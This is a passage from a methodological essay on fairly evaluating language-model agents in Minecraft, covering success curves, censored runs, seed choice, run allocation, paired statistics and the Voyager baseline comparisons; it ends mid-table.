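| Video PreTraining | 2.5% | 3% |

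JARVIS-1's success rate was 2.5 times that of Video PreTraining after 20 minutes and about four times after an hour. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents respond when a pickaxe wears out during a long dig. JARVIS-1 checks its inventory and makes a new one, while Video PreTraining starts mining with unsuitable tools or making things it doesn't need. A 20-minute limit would have hidden most of this difference because it mainly tests how quickly an agent gets underground.

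Success rates measured under different time limits are easy to mix up. The abstract of *JARVIS-1* claims a fivefold improvement in reliability over the best existing agents. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but 12.5% is exactly five times 2.5%, and the first rate comes from an hour of play and the second from 20 minutes. The paper also reports that about 12% of human players who knew where diamonds occur made the pickaxe within ten minutes. JARVIS-1 had six times as long to reach its 12.5%.

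### Success at every limit

A single success rate measures how often an agent finishes within one time limit. A success curve plots the share of runs that have succeeded against elapsed time, so it shows the success rate for every limit up to the longest one tested. In the invented example below, agents A and B each make five attempts at the same task with a limit of 60 minutes.

| | Minutes to success | Failed runs |
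|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10, 12 | 3 |
| Agent B | 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 | 0 |

With a limit of 15 minutes, A would succeed in 40% of its runs and B in none. With 33 minutes they would tie at 40%, and with 60 minutes B would reach 100% while A stayed at 40%. An experimenter could honestly report any of these three results. The curves show all three, and also show that A either succeeds quickly or gets stuck.

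The shape of a curve also helps in choosing the limit. If an agent's curve is still climbing steeply at the end, a longer run would probably change its score. If every curve has been flat for a long time, the money spent on play that rarely changes anything might be better spent on more runs. A short pilot experiment is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. But progress can resume after a flat stretch. Faldor and colleagues' team reached the End after 13 hours and 33 minutes and needed 13 more hours to destroy the ten crystals, so their run would count as a failure under a 24-hour limit.

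Plotting success against time requires no extra runs, since a 60-minute run already contains the results at 10, 20 and 30 minutes, as long as researchers record when each success happened. This works only if the agent doesn't know its time limit, as in Yi and colleagues' experiments. An agent that knows it has 20 minutes may dig straight down, while one that knows it has two hours may look for food and a bed first, so the start of a long run would not match a short run. If the agent knows the limit, each limit needs its own runs.

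The horizontal axis can be game time, tokens, iterations or money. Plotting the same runs on two of these axes is an easy way to check whether an agent's lead depends on the unit. An agent that leads on game time but trails on money needs less game time and more money to make the same progress, and readers can decide which matters more.

### Runs that stop before success

Failed runs make it hard to calculate a single figure for an agent's speed. When a run stops at the time limit, we don't know how long the agent would have needed, and statisticians call such a run *censored*. In the example, A's three failures show only that it would have needed more than 60 minutes, if it could have succeeded at all.

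Averaging only the successes gives 11 minutes for A and 34 for B, so A looks three times as fast. But this calculation discards A's failures, and it can reward an agent for giving up on hard cases. Counting each failure as 60 minutes gives

A: (10 + 12 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 5 = 40.4 minutes

B: (30 + 32 + 34 + 36 + 38) / 5 = 34 minutes

and B comes out ahead.

The second calculation has a proper name, the *restricted mean*. If Tᵢ is the time at which run i succeeds, L is the limit and n is the number of runs, it is

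M(L) = (1/n) × Σ min(Tᵢ, L)

It is the average time spent on the task before success or the limit L, whichever comes first. This equals the area above the success curve up to L, so an agent can lower it by succeeding more often or sooner.

The restricted mean is fairer than an average of successes, but it depends on the limit. For any limit L of 38 minutes or more, B's mean is 34 minutes and A's is (22 + 3L) / 5. The two are equal when L is about 49 minutes. With a 45-minute limit, A's mean would be 31.4 minutes, so A would look faster than B. The restricted mean is therefore meaningful only when reported with its limit, and the number of successes should be reported too. The median doesn't depend on what value a failure gets. B's median is 34 minutes, and A's is more than 60 because fewer than half of its runs succeeded.

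Published tables often average iterations over only the successful runs. In one of Wang and colleagues' unfamiliar tasks, making a golden sword, AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library succeeded in 1 of 3 runs, and Voyager without its library succeeded in all 3. The table gives 30 iterations for both. AutoGPT's figure must come from its single success, because two failures counted at the 50-iteration limit would by themselves put the average above 33. With failures counted as 50 iterations, AutoGPT's restricted mean is 43.3 and Voyager's is 30. Wang and colleagues print the number of successes next to each average, so a careful reader can see the difference.

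A run can also stop early for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a server crash. Suppose A makes a sixth attempt and the server crashes at minute 11. Calling this a failure lowers A's success rate to 2 of 6, or 33%, which is unfair to A. Dropping the run gives 2 of 5, or 40%, but ignores the 11 minutes in which A didn't succeed. The *Kaplan–Meier method*, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study, counts each run for as long as anyone observed it. At minute 10, one of six runs succeeds, so 5/6 remain. At minute 12, four runs are still in progress and one succeeds, so 3/4 of those remain. The estimated success rate is

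1 − (5/6 × 3/4) = 37.5%

This assumes that the crash had nothing to do with how well the run was going. If the agent's own program overloaded the server, the crash counts as a failure.

In experiments that end the run when the character dies, as Zhou and colleagues' do, a death should count as a failure at every later time on the curve, not as a censored run, because a dead character will never finish the task. Suppose A's three failures were deaths at minutes 5, 8 and 15. Entering them in the Kaplan–Meier calculation as censored runs would give an estimated success rate of 67%, although A succeeded in only 2 of 5 runs. The estimate is too high because the method assumes that the dead characters would have done as well as the survivors.

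Estimating the time between two events, such as making an iron pickaxe and finding a diamond, is harder. A run that gets its pickaxe after 50,000 of 72,000 ticks has only 22,000 left for the search, so runs with slow starts are censored soonest. If slow starters also tend to search slowly, the ordinary method would mostly count good searchers at the longer times and overestimate success. Yi and colleagues, who cite a 1999 method by Lin, Sun and Ying for this kind of data, estimate the chance of reaching a diamond within 40,000 ticks of getting the iron pickaxe for the five models with enough such runs. That chance was 27 to 65 percentage points lower with perception-grounded access than with loaded-state access, so the agents that had to search did worse even when timing started only once they had the right tool.

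## Choosing worlds and repeating runs

How quickly an agent finds a diamond depends on how well it searches and how far away the nearest diamond is. That distance varies between worlds, and two runs of the same agent can end very differently even in the same world. A fair comparison therefore needs carefully chosen worlds and enough repeated runs to separate skill from luck.

### How the world decides a result

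A new player gets wood within seconds in a forest, but may need minutes to reach the first tree in a desert or on a small island. Later, caves expose iron that the player would otherwise have to dig for, and a village can provide food, beds and sometimes iron tools.

People recording play for the BASALT competition had three minutes to find a cave. One succeeded in under three seconds, and another fell into a ravine and died in under five seconds. Neither recording is good evidence of how well the person plays.

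In one pair of single-stage diamond tests by Yi and colleagues, the character with loaded-state access travelled about 35 blocks, mined three nearby ore sites and had its diamond pickaxe after 1,286 ticks, or about a minute. The character with perception-grounded access started at the same spot, travelled about 466 blocks in 15 minutes and found no diamonds. If the nearest ore had been several hundred blocks away, loaded-state access would probably have helped much less, because it covers only the map around the character. The world can therefore change the gap between two agents as well as their scores.

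Dangers near the starting point can also dominate a result. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare their system, in which groups of three agents explore separate copies of a world and share what they learn, to a version of Voyager without its ready-made routines. Each Voyager agent died 228.9 times on average over 30 game days, and 203.1 of those deaths had the same cause as the previous death and happened within 16 blocks of it. Repeatedly dying this way is a real weakness in an agent, but all the runs used one seed, and the same danger might not exist on another.

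### Why two runs in one world differ

Restarting a world from its seed restores the terrain but not the events, because where monsters and animals appear and how they move are partly random. On a server that keeps running while the model generates a reply, a zombie will also be in a different place if the reply arrives two seconds later.

The model adds its own randomness. Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick something other than the most likely token. Yi and colleagues ran all six models at a temperature of 1.0, as the developers recommend, so the same prompt could produce different programs.

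A temperature of zero, at which the model always takes the most likely token, doesn't guarantee identical replies either. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) explains that graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which leads to tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges. A Minecraft agent could then dig into a different hillside, for example.

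These differences add up over a long run. Yuan and colleagues ran their full system ten times with the same model on one seed, and it obtained obsidian in four of those runs. Voyager's deaths per agent ranged from 121.7 in one run to 412.0 in another. Yi and colleagues' DeepSeek agent started from the same point in all 30 of its perception-grounded attempts at the diamond stage and succeeded in 11.

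Some developers remove randomness from the game itself. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Minetester for experiments in Minetest, an open-source engine similar to Minecraft. Minetester passes extra information between the player's program and the server to keep the game deterministic, so the same actions always have the same consequences.

Michael E's *Bedrock-RL* describes a deterministic framework for training and testing agents that work from images. It replaces the ordinary Java version of the game with a faster simulation and records the seeds behind its data. Several attempts can also start from the same state, so differences in world difficulty don't distort the comparison. But the simulation is a different program from Minecraft, so a result should be checked in the game itself before anyone relies on it there.

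The example that comes with Bedrock-RL also shows how noisy results can be. After ten training steps, a small model became more likely to select an iron pickaxe at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but its improvement on single attempts was not statistically conclusive. The developers present the example as a check that their software works. Pass@3 can make a gain look larger. If the chance of success in one attempt rises from 10% to 20%, pass@3 rises from 27% to 49%.

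Deterministic play is very useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't replace repeated runs, because ten identical replays of a successful run are still one observation. An experimenter who removes the randomness has to deliberately vary the world, the starting point or the random numbers behind the model's choices between runs.

### One map or many

Yuan and colleagues ran everything on seed 7. Thirty game days are ten hours of game time, so repeating each condition in several worlds would have taken much longer. Using one map also means that every system faces the same terrain. The ten runs in each condition measure how well the systems do on seed 7, but not how much the results would change on another seed. The researchers name the single seed as a limitation.

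PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env* documents an environment that generates a new random world for every attempt. Its developers used it for DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds by trial and error. Generating new worlds works well for a program that plays many times, because easy and hard worlds average out. It works much less well for comparing agents over ten runs each, because one agent might start in three deserts and the other in none.

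Having every agent play the same fixed list of worlds avoids both problems. Yi and colleagues used ten worlds, with five runs in each world for every combination of model and access rule. They started every run from a saved copy of the world, which protects against changes in how a seed generates terrain and gives every agent the same starting situation.

### Natural maps and built scenes

An experimenter can build a scene for each task instead of using natural terrain, as Ju and colleagues did in *MineExplorer*. Because their scenes contain what the agent needs, runs can be short and results depend less on luck. But the designer decides how far away things are and how well they are hidden, so a high score may not carry over to natural terrain. Natural maps include the distractions and long walks that are part of the game, but an agent may use most of its budget on a search that has little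 to do with the ability under test.

BASALT's organisers used natural terrain but chose the type of landscape for each task. Agents looked for caves from a plain, made waterfalls in mountains and built houses in a village, with the necessary materials already in their inventories. Yi and colleagues' single-stage tests also combine natural terrain with a chosen starting place.

Built scenes are clearly better for checking the interface. Yi and colleagues ran their hidden-ore and moved-sheep tests in flat worlds without monsters, so nothing else could interfere.

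I would use built scenes with several layouts to measure one skill, such as shearing a sheep, but claims about playing Minecraft require tests on natural maps.

### Choosing the seeds

A developer who chooses world seeds after seeing results can make an agent look far better than it is. In an invented example, two equally good agents each play once in each of 20 worlds, and each agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points. The gap between their scores in one world then has a standard deviation of about 42 points. If one agent's developer reports only the world where that agent did best against the other, the reported lead will average about 79 points.

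A developer may choose a familiar seed in good faith because the agent works in that world, without remembering how many other seeds it failed on. If the developer doesn't publish the seed, readers can't tell how typical the world is or repeat the experiment.

Minecraft speedrunners keep separate records for random seeds and for seeds chosen in advance, because a good seed can save a lot of time. Faldor and colleagues reported that their agents started in a randomly generated world, with no scouting of seeds beforehand, which is an important detail for the same reason.

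The safest method is to fix a rule for choosing seeds before any agent plays. Yi and colleagues used seeds 100 to 109, and consecutive numbers leave little room for picking favourable worlds. Drawing the seeds from a public source that the experimenter can't influence, such as a lottery result, would leave even less.

Yi and colleagues adjusted awkward starting points in five of their ten worlds, moving the character inland from a shore or down from the top of a tree. All agents start from the adjusted points, so the changes don't favour any of them. The changes probably make the worlds slightly easier than those an ordinary player gets, and they remove any test of how an agent copes with a bad start. They are acceptable because the researchers made them before saving the worlds and reported how many there were. Moving a starting point after seeing an agent fail there would be much harder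 to defend.

### Keeping test worlds separate

Developers improve an agent by watching it fail and changing its prompts or tools. If they always use the same few worlds, some of the changes will suit only those worlds. A prompt might advise looking for iron in hills because the development world has iron in its hills, and an agent with a memory might store the iron's coordinates.

Testing therefore needs worlds that played no part in development. The published rules of the benchmark that grew out of BASALT reserve 11 seeds for each of its four tasks, 44 in all, for final evaluation. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) describes an agent that learns from images. It was trained on more than 100,000 generated Minecraft tasks and tested in environments it had not seen. Yi and colleagues also forbid the model and the harness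 from carrying facts about a test world, such as where its ores are, but allow general knowledge, such as recipes and the depths at which ores occur.

The knowledge-transfer experiment in *OpenKAGE* lacked this separation. Yuan and colleagues gave a new group of agents, running on a weaker model, the knowledge that an earlier group had collected in 30 days. Seven of nine agents with this knowledge found diamonds, compared with three of nine without it. But the new group played on seed 7, as the earlier group had. The system instructs agents to leave coordinates out of shared notes but doesn't check that they do, so the notes may contain facts about that map. Repeating the test on a new seed would show how much of the gain comes from general knowledge. Wang and colleagues used a new world when they tested whether Voyager's skill library helped with unfamiliar tasks.

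Publishing test seeds also lets later developers explore those worlds before they finish their agents. One solution is to use the published list to compare with older results and draw a second list once the new agent is final. Running the agent on both lists would also show whether developers' familiarity with the published worlds affects the results.

### What a few runs can show

An agent that succeeds in all three of its runs may still have a true success rate well below 100%. An agent that succeeds only half the time would also succeed in all three runs in one experiment out of eight, on average. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method of calculating it produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

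An agent with true success rate p succeeds three times in a row with probability p³. The exact method sets the lower end of the interval at the rate for which this probability is 2.5%:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29

The interval therefore runs from 29% to 100%. The next table gives exact intervals for other numbers of runs.

| Runs | If all succeed | If half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29–100% | – |
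| 10 | 69–100% | 19–81% |
| 30 | 88–100% | 31–69% |
| 50 | 93–100% | 36–64% |
| 100 | 96–100% | 40–60% |

If an agent is run once and succeeds, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 2.5% to 100%. The interval is still wide after 50 runs if the agent succeeds in about half of them.

Statisticians often use *Fisher's exact test* to compare two agents. Suppose agent A succeeds in all three of its runs and agent B in none of its three. If the agents were equally good, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. Of the 20 ways to choose three runs from six, only two give all the successes to one agent, so the probability of a result this extreme, called the *p-value*, is 2/20 = 0.10.

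Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. In a two-sided permutation test comparing two agents, the p-value is smallest when every run of one agent scores higher than every run of the other. With three runs per agent, that minimum is 2/20 = 0.10, so no result can be significant. It falls to 2/70 = 0.03 with four runs each and 2/252 = 0.008 with five.

The test is useful for checking published results. In Liu and colleagues' zombie fights, the model trained on Minecraft questions won 8 of 8 and the original model won 4 of 8. The test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the result is not decisive. The trained model may well be better, and a few more fights would probably have settled the question.

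Detecting a smaller difference takes many more runs. If one agent's true success rate is 60% and another's is 40%, an experiment needs about 97 runs of each to have an 80% chance of a significant result. With perception-grounded access, Kimi reached a diamond in 72% of runs and DeepSeek in 32%. If those were their true success rates, about 24 runs of each would be enough. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

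Runs are often less independent than they look. In *OpenKAGE*, 6 of 30 agents with the full system obtained obsidian, compared with none of the 30 control agents, which had the same model and tools but no lasting memory or skill library. Counting each agent as a run gives a p-value of 0.02. But agents in a group of three share what they learn, so one agent's discovery can help the other two. The test should therefore count each group as one run, which gives 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 and a p-value of 0.09. The overall evidence for the system is stronger than this one comparison, since groups obtained obsidian with all four models that Yuan and colleagues tried, and control agents obtained it with none of them.

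### Dividing fifty runs among worlds

An experimenter who can run each agent fifty times could do all the runs in one world, five in each of ten worlds, or one in each of fifty. The best choice depends on how much results vary between worlds and between runs in the same world.

Let s_w be the standard deviation of an agent's true average score from one world to another, and s_r the standard deviation of its score between runs in the same world. With W worlds and R runs in each, the variance of the overall average is

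s_w² / W + s_r² / (W × R)

The first term comes from which worlds happened to be chosen, and only using more worlds can reduce it. The second comes from chance variation between runs, and it shrinks as the total number of runs grows. The square root of their sum is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured average and the agent's true average over all worlds.

Suppose s_w is 20 points and s_r is 30. These numbers are invented.

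| Worlds | Runs in each | World term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 18 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 80 | 18 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 18 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 5.1 |

With only one world, the standard error would stay above 20 points even after a million runs. For a total of fifty runs, the average is most precise when each run uses a different world.

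There are still good reasons to repeat runs in each world. Without repeats, an experimenter can't tell whether a low score came from a hard world or a bad run. Worlds may also take time to check and prepare. If preparing a world costs c_w and a run costs c_r, the most economical number of runs per world is

R = (s_r / s_w) × √(c_w / c_r)

With the numbers above, if a new world uses as much of the budget as four runs, R is 1.5 × 2 = 3. If it uses as much as one run, R is 1.5, so one or two runs in each world are enough. If new worlds use none of the budget, one run in each is best.

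A pilot experiment can estimate both kinds of variation. The variance between runs in the same world gives s_r². The variance between the world averages is larger than s_w² because each average also includes some run-to-run variation, so the experimenter has to subtract s_r² / R. If the averages of five runs per world have a variance of 580 and s_r² is 900, then s_w² is 580 − 900/5 = 400.

Recent experiments have divided their runs in very different ways. The last column below shows the standard error each design would have if scores varied as in the invented example. The real scores use other scales, so these figures are useful only for comparing the designs. For *OpenKAGE*, a run is one group of three agents.

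| Experiment | Worlds | Runs per agent and condition | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faldor and colleagues, dragon | 1 | 1 | 36.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, knowledge transfer | 1 | 3 | 26.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, main comparison | 1 | 10 | 22.1 |
| Yi and colleagues, single stages | 1 | 30 | 20.7 |
| Yi and colleagues, full runs | 10 | 50 | 7.6 |

These standard errors are for claims about Minecraft worlds in general. For a claim about one particular world, the world term drops out, and thirty runs would give a standard error of 5.5. Yi and colleagues' comparison of people with DeepSeek in the diamond stage illustrates the difference. People succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and DeepSeek in 11 of 30, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.009. This is convincing evidence that people did better from that starting point, but it doesn't show how large their advantage would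 be elsewhere.

### Comparing agents world by world

When two agents play the same worlds, an experimenter can make a *paired comparison* by subtracting one agent's score from the other's in each world and averaging the differences. A world with diamonds close to the start raises both scores, so the subtraction removes much of its effect.

| World | Agent A | Agent B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 176 | +14 |
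| 2 | 160 | 150 | +10 |
| 3 | 150 | 148 | +2 |
| 4 | 130 | 112 | +18 |
| 5 | 100 | 104 | −4 |
| 6 | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| Average | 133.3 | 125.3 | +8.0 |

The scores range from 62 to 190, mostly because some worlds are harder than others. If the experimenter treated the two columns as unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 24.3 points, and a lead of 8 would be almost no evidence of a real difference. The differences between the two scores in each world range only from −4 to +18, and their average has a standard error of 3.3.

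The gain from pairing depends on how similarly the worlds treat the two agents. Let s_d be the standard deviation, from world to world, of A's true advantage over B. The variance of the average difference is then

s_d² / W + 2 × s_r² / (W × R)

If s_d is 10, s_r is 30 as before, and each agent plays five runs in each of the same ten worlds, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points. If each agent had its own ten worlds, the standard error would be 10.8 points. Pairing requires no extra runs, only that both agents start from the same place, at the same time of day and in the same version of the game.

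#### The bootstrap over worlds

Yi and colleagues calculated their uncertainty ranges with a method called the *bootstrap*. They first averaged the five runs for each model, world and access rule, then took the difference between the two access rules in each world. Next, they drew ten worlds at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and averaged the differences for the worlds drawn. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. For DeepSeek on the route to the End portal, loaded-state access added 37.2 points, with an interval from 30.8 to 44.2.

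The program should draw whole worlds instead of individual runs. Five runs in one world share its terrain, so they carry less information than five runs in five worlds. In the example with fifty runs in ten worlds, treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of 5.1 for an agent's average, but the correct figure is 7.6.

The bootstrap interval can be too narrow when there are few worlds. For the six worlds in the table, the interval for A's advantage is roughly 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero. An exact *sign-flip test* is more conservative. If the two agents were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, and in six of them the average is at least 8 points above or below zero. The p-value is 6/64 = 0.09, so the evidence for A is suggestive at best.

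Yi and colleagues added this test because ten worlds are few for a bootstrap. Ten worlds give 1,024 possible sign patterns, so when the difference has the same sign in all ten, the p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. This happened for five of the six models on the route to the End portal. The exception was Qwen 3.5 9B, the weakest model, which did better with loaded-state access in six worlds, the same in one and worse in three, giving a p-value of 0.16.

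Counting the worlds in which each side did better also shows how consistent an effect is. In the collecting task, loaded-state access raised Kimi's average number of item types over the course of a run by 23.3 (p = 0.02), but Kimi did worse with this access in three of the ten worlds.

Two agents can be paired on the same world even if it is harder for one of them. For example, one may walk north into a village while the other goes south into a swamp. Repeated runs in the same world reduce the effect of this luck, and the differences between worlds show how much of it remains.

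### Many tasks and many comparisons

The variance formula also applies to tasks. To measure average ability over a large pool of tasks, a hundred tasks with one run each usually give a better estimate than ten tasks with ten runs each, because tasks differ from one another. The bootstrap can then resample tasks instead of worlds. But if all hundred tasks use one world, they share its terrain, and the interval will be too narrow for claims about other worlds. Giving each task its own world, and using the same pairs of task and world for every agent, avoids this.

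Testing many tasks separately creates another problem. Suppose two equally good agents play 20 tasks and the experimenter tests each task for a difference at the 0.05 threshold. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. With five runs per agent on each task, no result could meet it, since even five successes against none give a p-value of 0.008. With six runs, only six successes against none would pass, at 0.002. It's usually better to choose one main measure, such as the average over all tasks, before the first run and treat single-task results as hints for later experiments.

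The same caution applies to ablations. Yuan and colleagues compared their full system with versions that each lacked one part, and looked at deaths, tools, obsidian and the Nether. Six of 30 agents with the full system obtained obsidian, compared with two of 30 when the groups could not share knowledge. Even if all the agents were independent, the p-value for this difference would be 0.25. They suggest that sharing helps agents get further, but state that ten runs per condition can't show which components the system depends on.

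### Runs that crash

Long runs sometimes end because a server crashes or a model provider stops responding. The Kaplan–Meier method can use the time before the crash, but the experimenter also has to decide whether to run the agent again. That decision shouldn't depend on how the run was going. If someone repeats a failed run because it contains an odd error message, but nobody checks the successful runs for similar errors, the measured success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved.

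Take an agent that succeeds in 40% of its runs. If the experimenter discards a quarter of the failures as crashes and repeats them until each has a result that counts, the reported success rate becomes

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 47%

The agent has gained seven points without playing any better.

A written rule prevents most of this. If something outside the agent, such as a power cut, ends a run, the researchers repeat it in the same world with the same settings. Failures that the agent causes, such as a program that loops forever or fills the server's memory, count against the agent. Where possible, somebody who doesn't know which agent was playing should use the logs to sort the doubtful cases. The report should give the number of discarded runs for each agent, because a difference such as eight crashes for one and none for the other would itself be a finding.

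Repeating lost runs matters especially in paired comparisons. If agent A has no result in the hardest world, averaging its other results makes its score too high. When a run can't be repeated, the experimenter should average the remaining runs in that world and still give the world the same weight as the others. If one agent has no runs left in a world, the experimenter has to drop that world for both agents and should say so in the report.

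## Choosing baselines and running them fairly

If an agent finds a diamond in 40% of its runs, readers can judge whether that is good only by seeing what baselines achieve under the same conditions. The new agent's developers usually choose and set up those baselines themselves. The best-known example is the comparison in the 2023 Voyager paper by Wang and colleagues, and later developers have used Voyager as a baseline.

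### Voyager and its three rivals

Wang and colleagues knew of no language-model agent that could play Minecraft without modification, so they adapted three existing methods designed for text-based work: ReAct, AutoGPT and Reflexion, which adds to ReAct a step where the model reflects on its mistakes. In the Minecraft versions, GPT-4 writes programs for Mineflayer, as it does in Voyager. All three baselines had the same task, to explore the world and get as many items as possible.

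All four agents receive a description of the character's situation and the messages that programs print during play. They differ in the rest of the harness.

| | ReAct | Reflexion | AutoGPT | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages from the interpreter | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Check on whether a task is complete | no | yes | no | yes |
| Source of the next task | none | none | GPT-4 splits the goal | automatic curriculum |
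| Skill library | no | no | no | yes |

Each agent made three runs of 160 prompting iterations. The next table gives the average number of iterations before the first tool of each material, the standard deviation across runs, and the number of successful runs.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
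| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | 0/3 |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | 0/3 |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The claim that Voyager reaches milestones up to 15.3 times faster comes from the first column, where 92 / 6 = 15.3. The ratio is 8.5 for stone and 6.4 for iron. Wang and colleagues also report that Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the baselines and found 3.3 times as many types of item. They list the items from every run, and counting them gives these totals.

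| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 | 62.7 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 | 19.3 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

### How well the claims hold up

Voyager's lead over AutoGPT in item types is convincing because its worst run found more than twice as many types as AutoGPT's best. Three runs per agent are too few for a significant result in a permutation test, but equally good agents would be very unlikely to produce a gap this wide. A newer version of GPT-4 also gave roughly the same performance.

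The figure of 15.3 is much weaker because AutoGPT's average is so uncertain. Runs of 50, 51 and 175 iterations would have an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 72, and so would runs of 11, 115 and 150. AutoGPT's middle run would take 8.5 times as long as Voyager's average in the first case and 19 times as long in the second. The usual 95% interval for AutoGPT's three-run average would extend from below zero to about 270 iterations.

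AutoGPT's figures also contradict each other. If all three runs made an iron tool within 160 iterations, and the average was 135, none could have made it before iteration 85. The standard deviation could then be no more than 43, but the table gives 103, so at least one of the times must exceed 160. The item list for AutoGPT's first run also contains no tools, although the table reports three successes out of three for wood, stone and iron. A slow run may have continued past the limit. In that case, AutoGPT made tools within the budget in only two of its three runs, and the averages include times from outside it.

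Most of AutoGPT's delay came before its first tool. It took an average of 92 iterations to reach wooden tools, while Voyager took 6, a ratio of 15.3. From wood to iron, AutoGPT needed 43 more iterations on average (135 − 92) and Voyager needed 15 (21 − 6), so Voyager was about three times as fast over that stretch.

The prompts may explain part of this. Voyager's curriculum prompt contains an example where the character has nothing and the next task is to obtain a wood log. Another prompt in the curriculum suggests questions about making a wooden pickaxe and finding diamond ore. These are the first steps toward the tools in the table, but the rivals' task doesn't mention tools. Choosing good tasks is a legitimate part of Voyager's design, but an experimenter could have given AutoGPT the same examples.

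Other choices in the adaptation also held the rivals back. ReAct had to write JavaScript without seeing the interpreter's error messages. AutoGPT moved on to the next subgoal whenever a program ran without an error, even if the character had gathered nothing. Reflexion had Voyager's critic but no concrete tasks for it to check. Wang and colleagues call the adaptations their best effort and describe them openly, so readers can see these weaknesses. Still, Voyager was compared only with these versions, and a Minecraft expert assigned to improve AutoGPT would probably have narrowed the gap.

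The claim about diamond tools rests on one of Voyager's three runs, which ended with a diamond sword. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and AutoGPT's zero in three is compatible with rates up to 71%. The result shows that Voyager can make a diamond tool, but it is almost no evidence that Voyager does so more often than the other agents.

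### Unfamiliar tasks in a new world

After the exploration runs, Wang and colleagues gave the agents the four unfamiliar tasks described earlier. The table lists the results by task, with iterations averaged over the successful attempts.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Reflexion, AutoGPT | 0/3 each | 0/3 each | 0/3 each | 0/3 each |
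| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | 0/3 | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) |

This test is more informative than the exploration test in one respect, because GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT, which removed the advantage of Voyager's curriculum. Even without its library, Voyager did far better than AutoGPT, and the main remaining difference between them was Voyager's critic.

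The library made Voyager faster, by 22% for the lava bucket and 40% for the golden sword, but added only one success. AutoGPT succeeded four more times with the library, but this is weak evidence that the library helps AutoGPT too, since Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09 even if the attempts are independent.

### What the ablations leave open

Ablated versions of an agent also serve as baselines, since each differs from the full agent in only one part. Wang and colleagues changed six parts of Voyager and measured how many item types each version found.

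| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice of the next task | 93% fewer item types |
| No critic | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | 82% fewer (Voyager found 5.7 times as many) |
| Handwritten list of ten tasks | fewer |
| No skill library | progress levels off later in the run |
| No game messages, or no error messages | fewer |

If the full agent found about 63 types, these percentages correspond to about 4 types with random tasks and 17 without the critic. The 17 is close to the 19 found by AutoGPT, which also had no critic.

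Three of these baselines were weaker than they needed to be. The version without a critic always wrote a program and revised it three times, even if the first attempt had worked. It spent four iterations on every task, so it could try at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations, while the normal agent can finish an easy task in one. Part of the 73% drop comes from those extra rounds. A version that moved on after the first program that ran without errors would have shown how much the critic's check itself contributes.

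The handwritten curriculum was the ten-step list that ends with mining one diamond. Following it yields little more than a dozen types of item, so it couldn't have done well on a count of item types. A more natural measure would have been how many runs reached a diamond, and on that measure a fixed list might have been a very strong baseline.

The random curriculum drew its tasks in random order from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. An agent with no items will waste its iterations on a task such as making a diamond sword. The result shows that order matters, but comparing GPT-4 with a simple rule, such as always choosing the easiest item not yet made, would have been a fairer test of whether it chooses tasks well.

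### How later papers use Voyager

Later developers have copied Voyager's published figures, rerun its code with a different model, or left Voyager out of their comparisons. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) both copied the figures and reran the code in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*. Their agent, PSN, stores its skills as a network of programs that call one another. When a task fails, PSN traces the failure through the network and repairs the programs responsible. The table shows iterations and successful runs.

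| Agent | Model | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|
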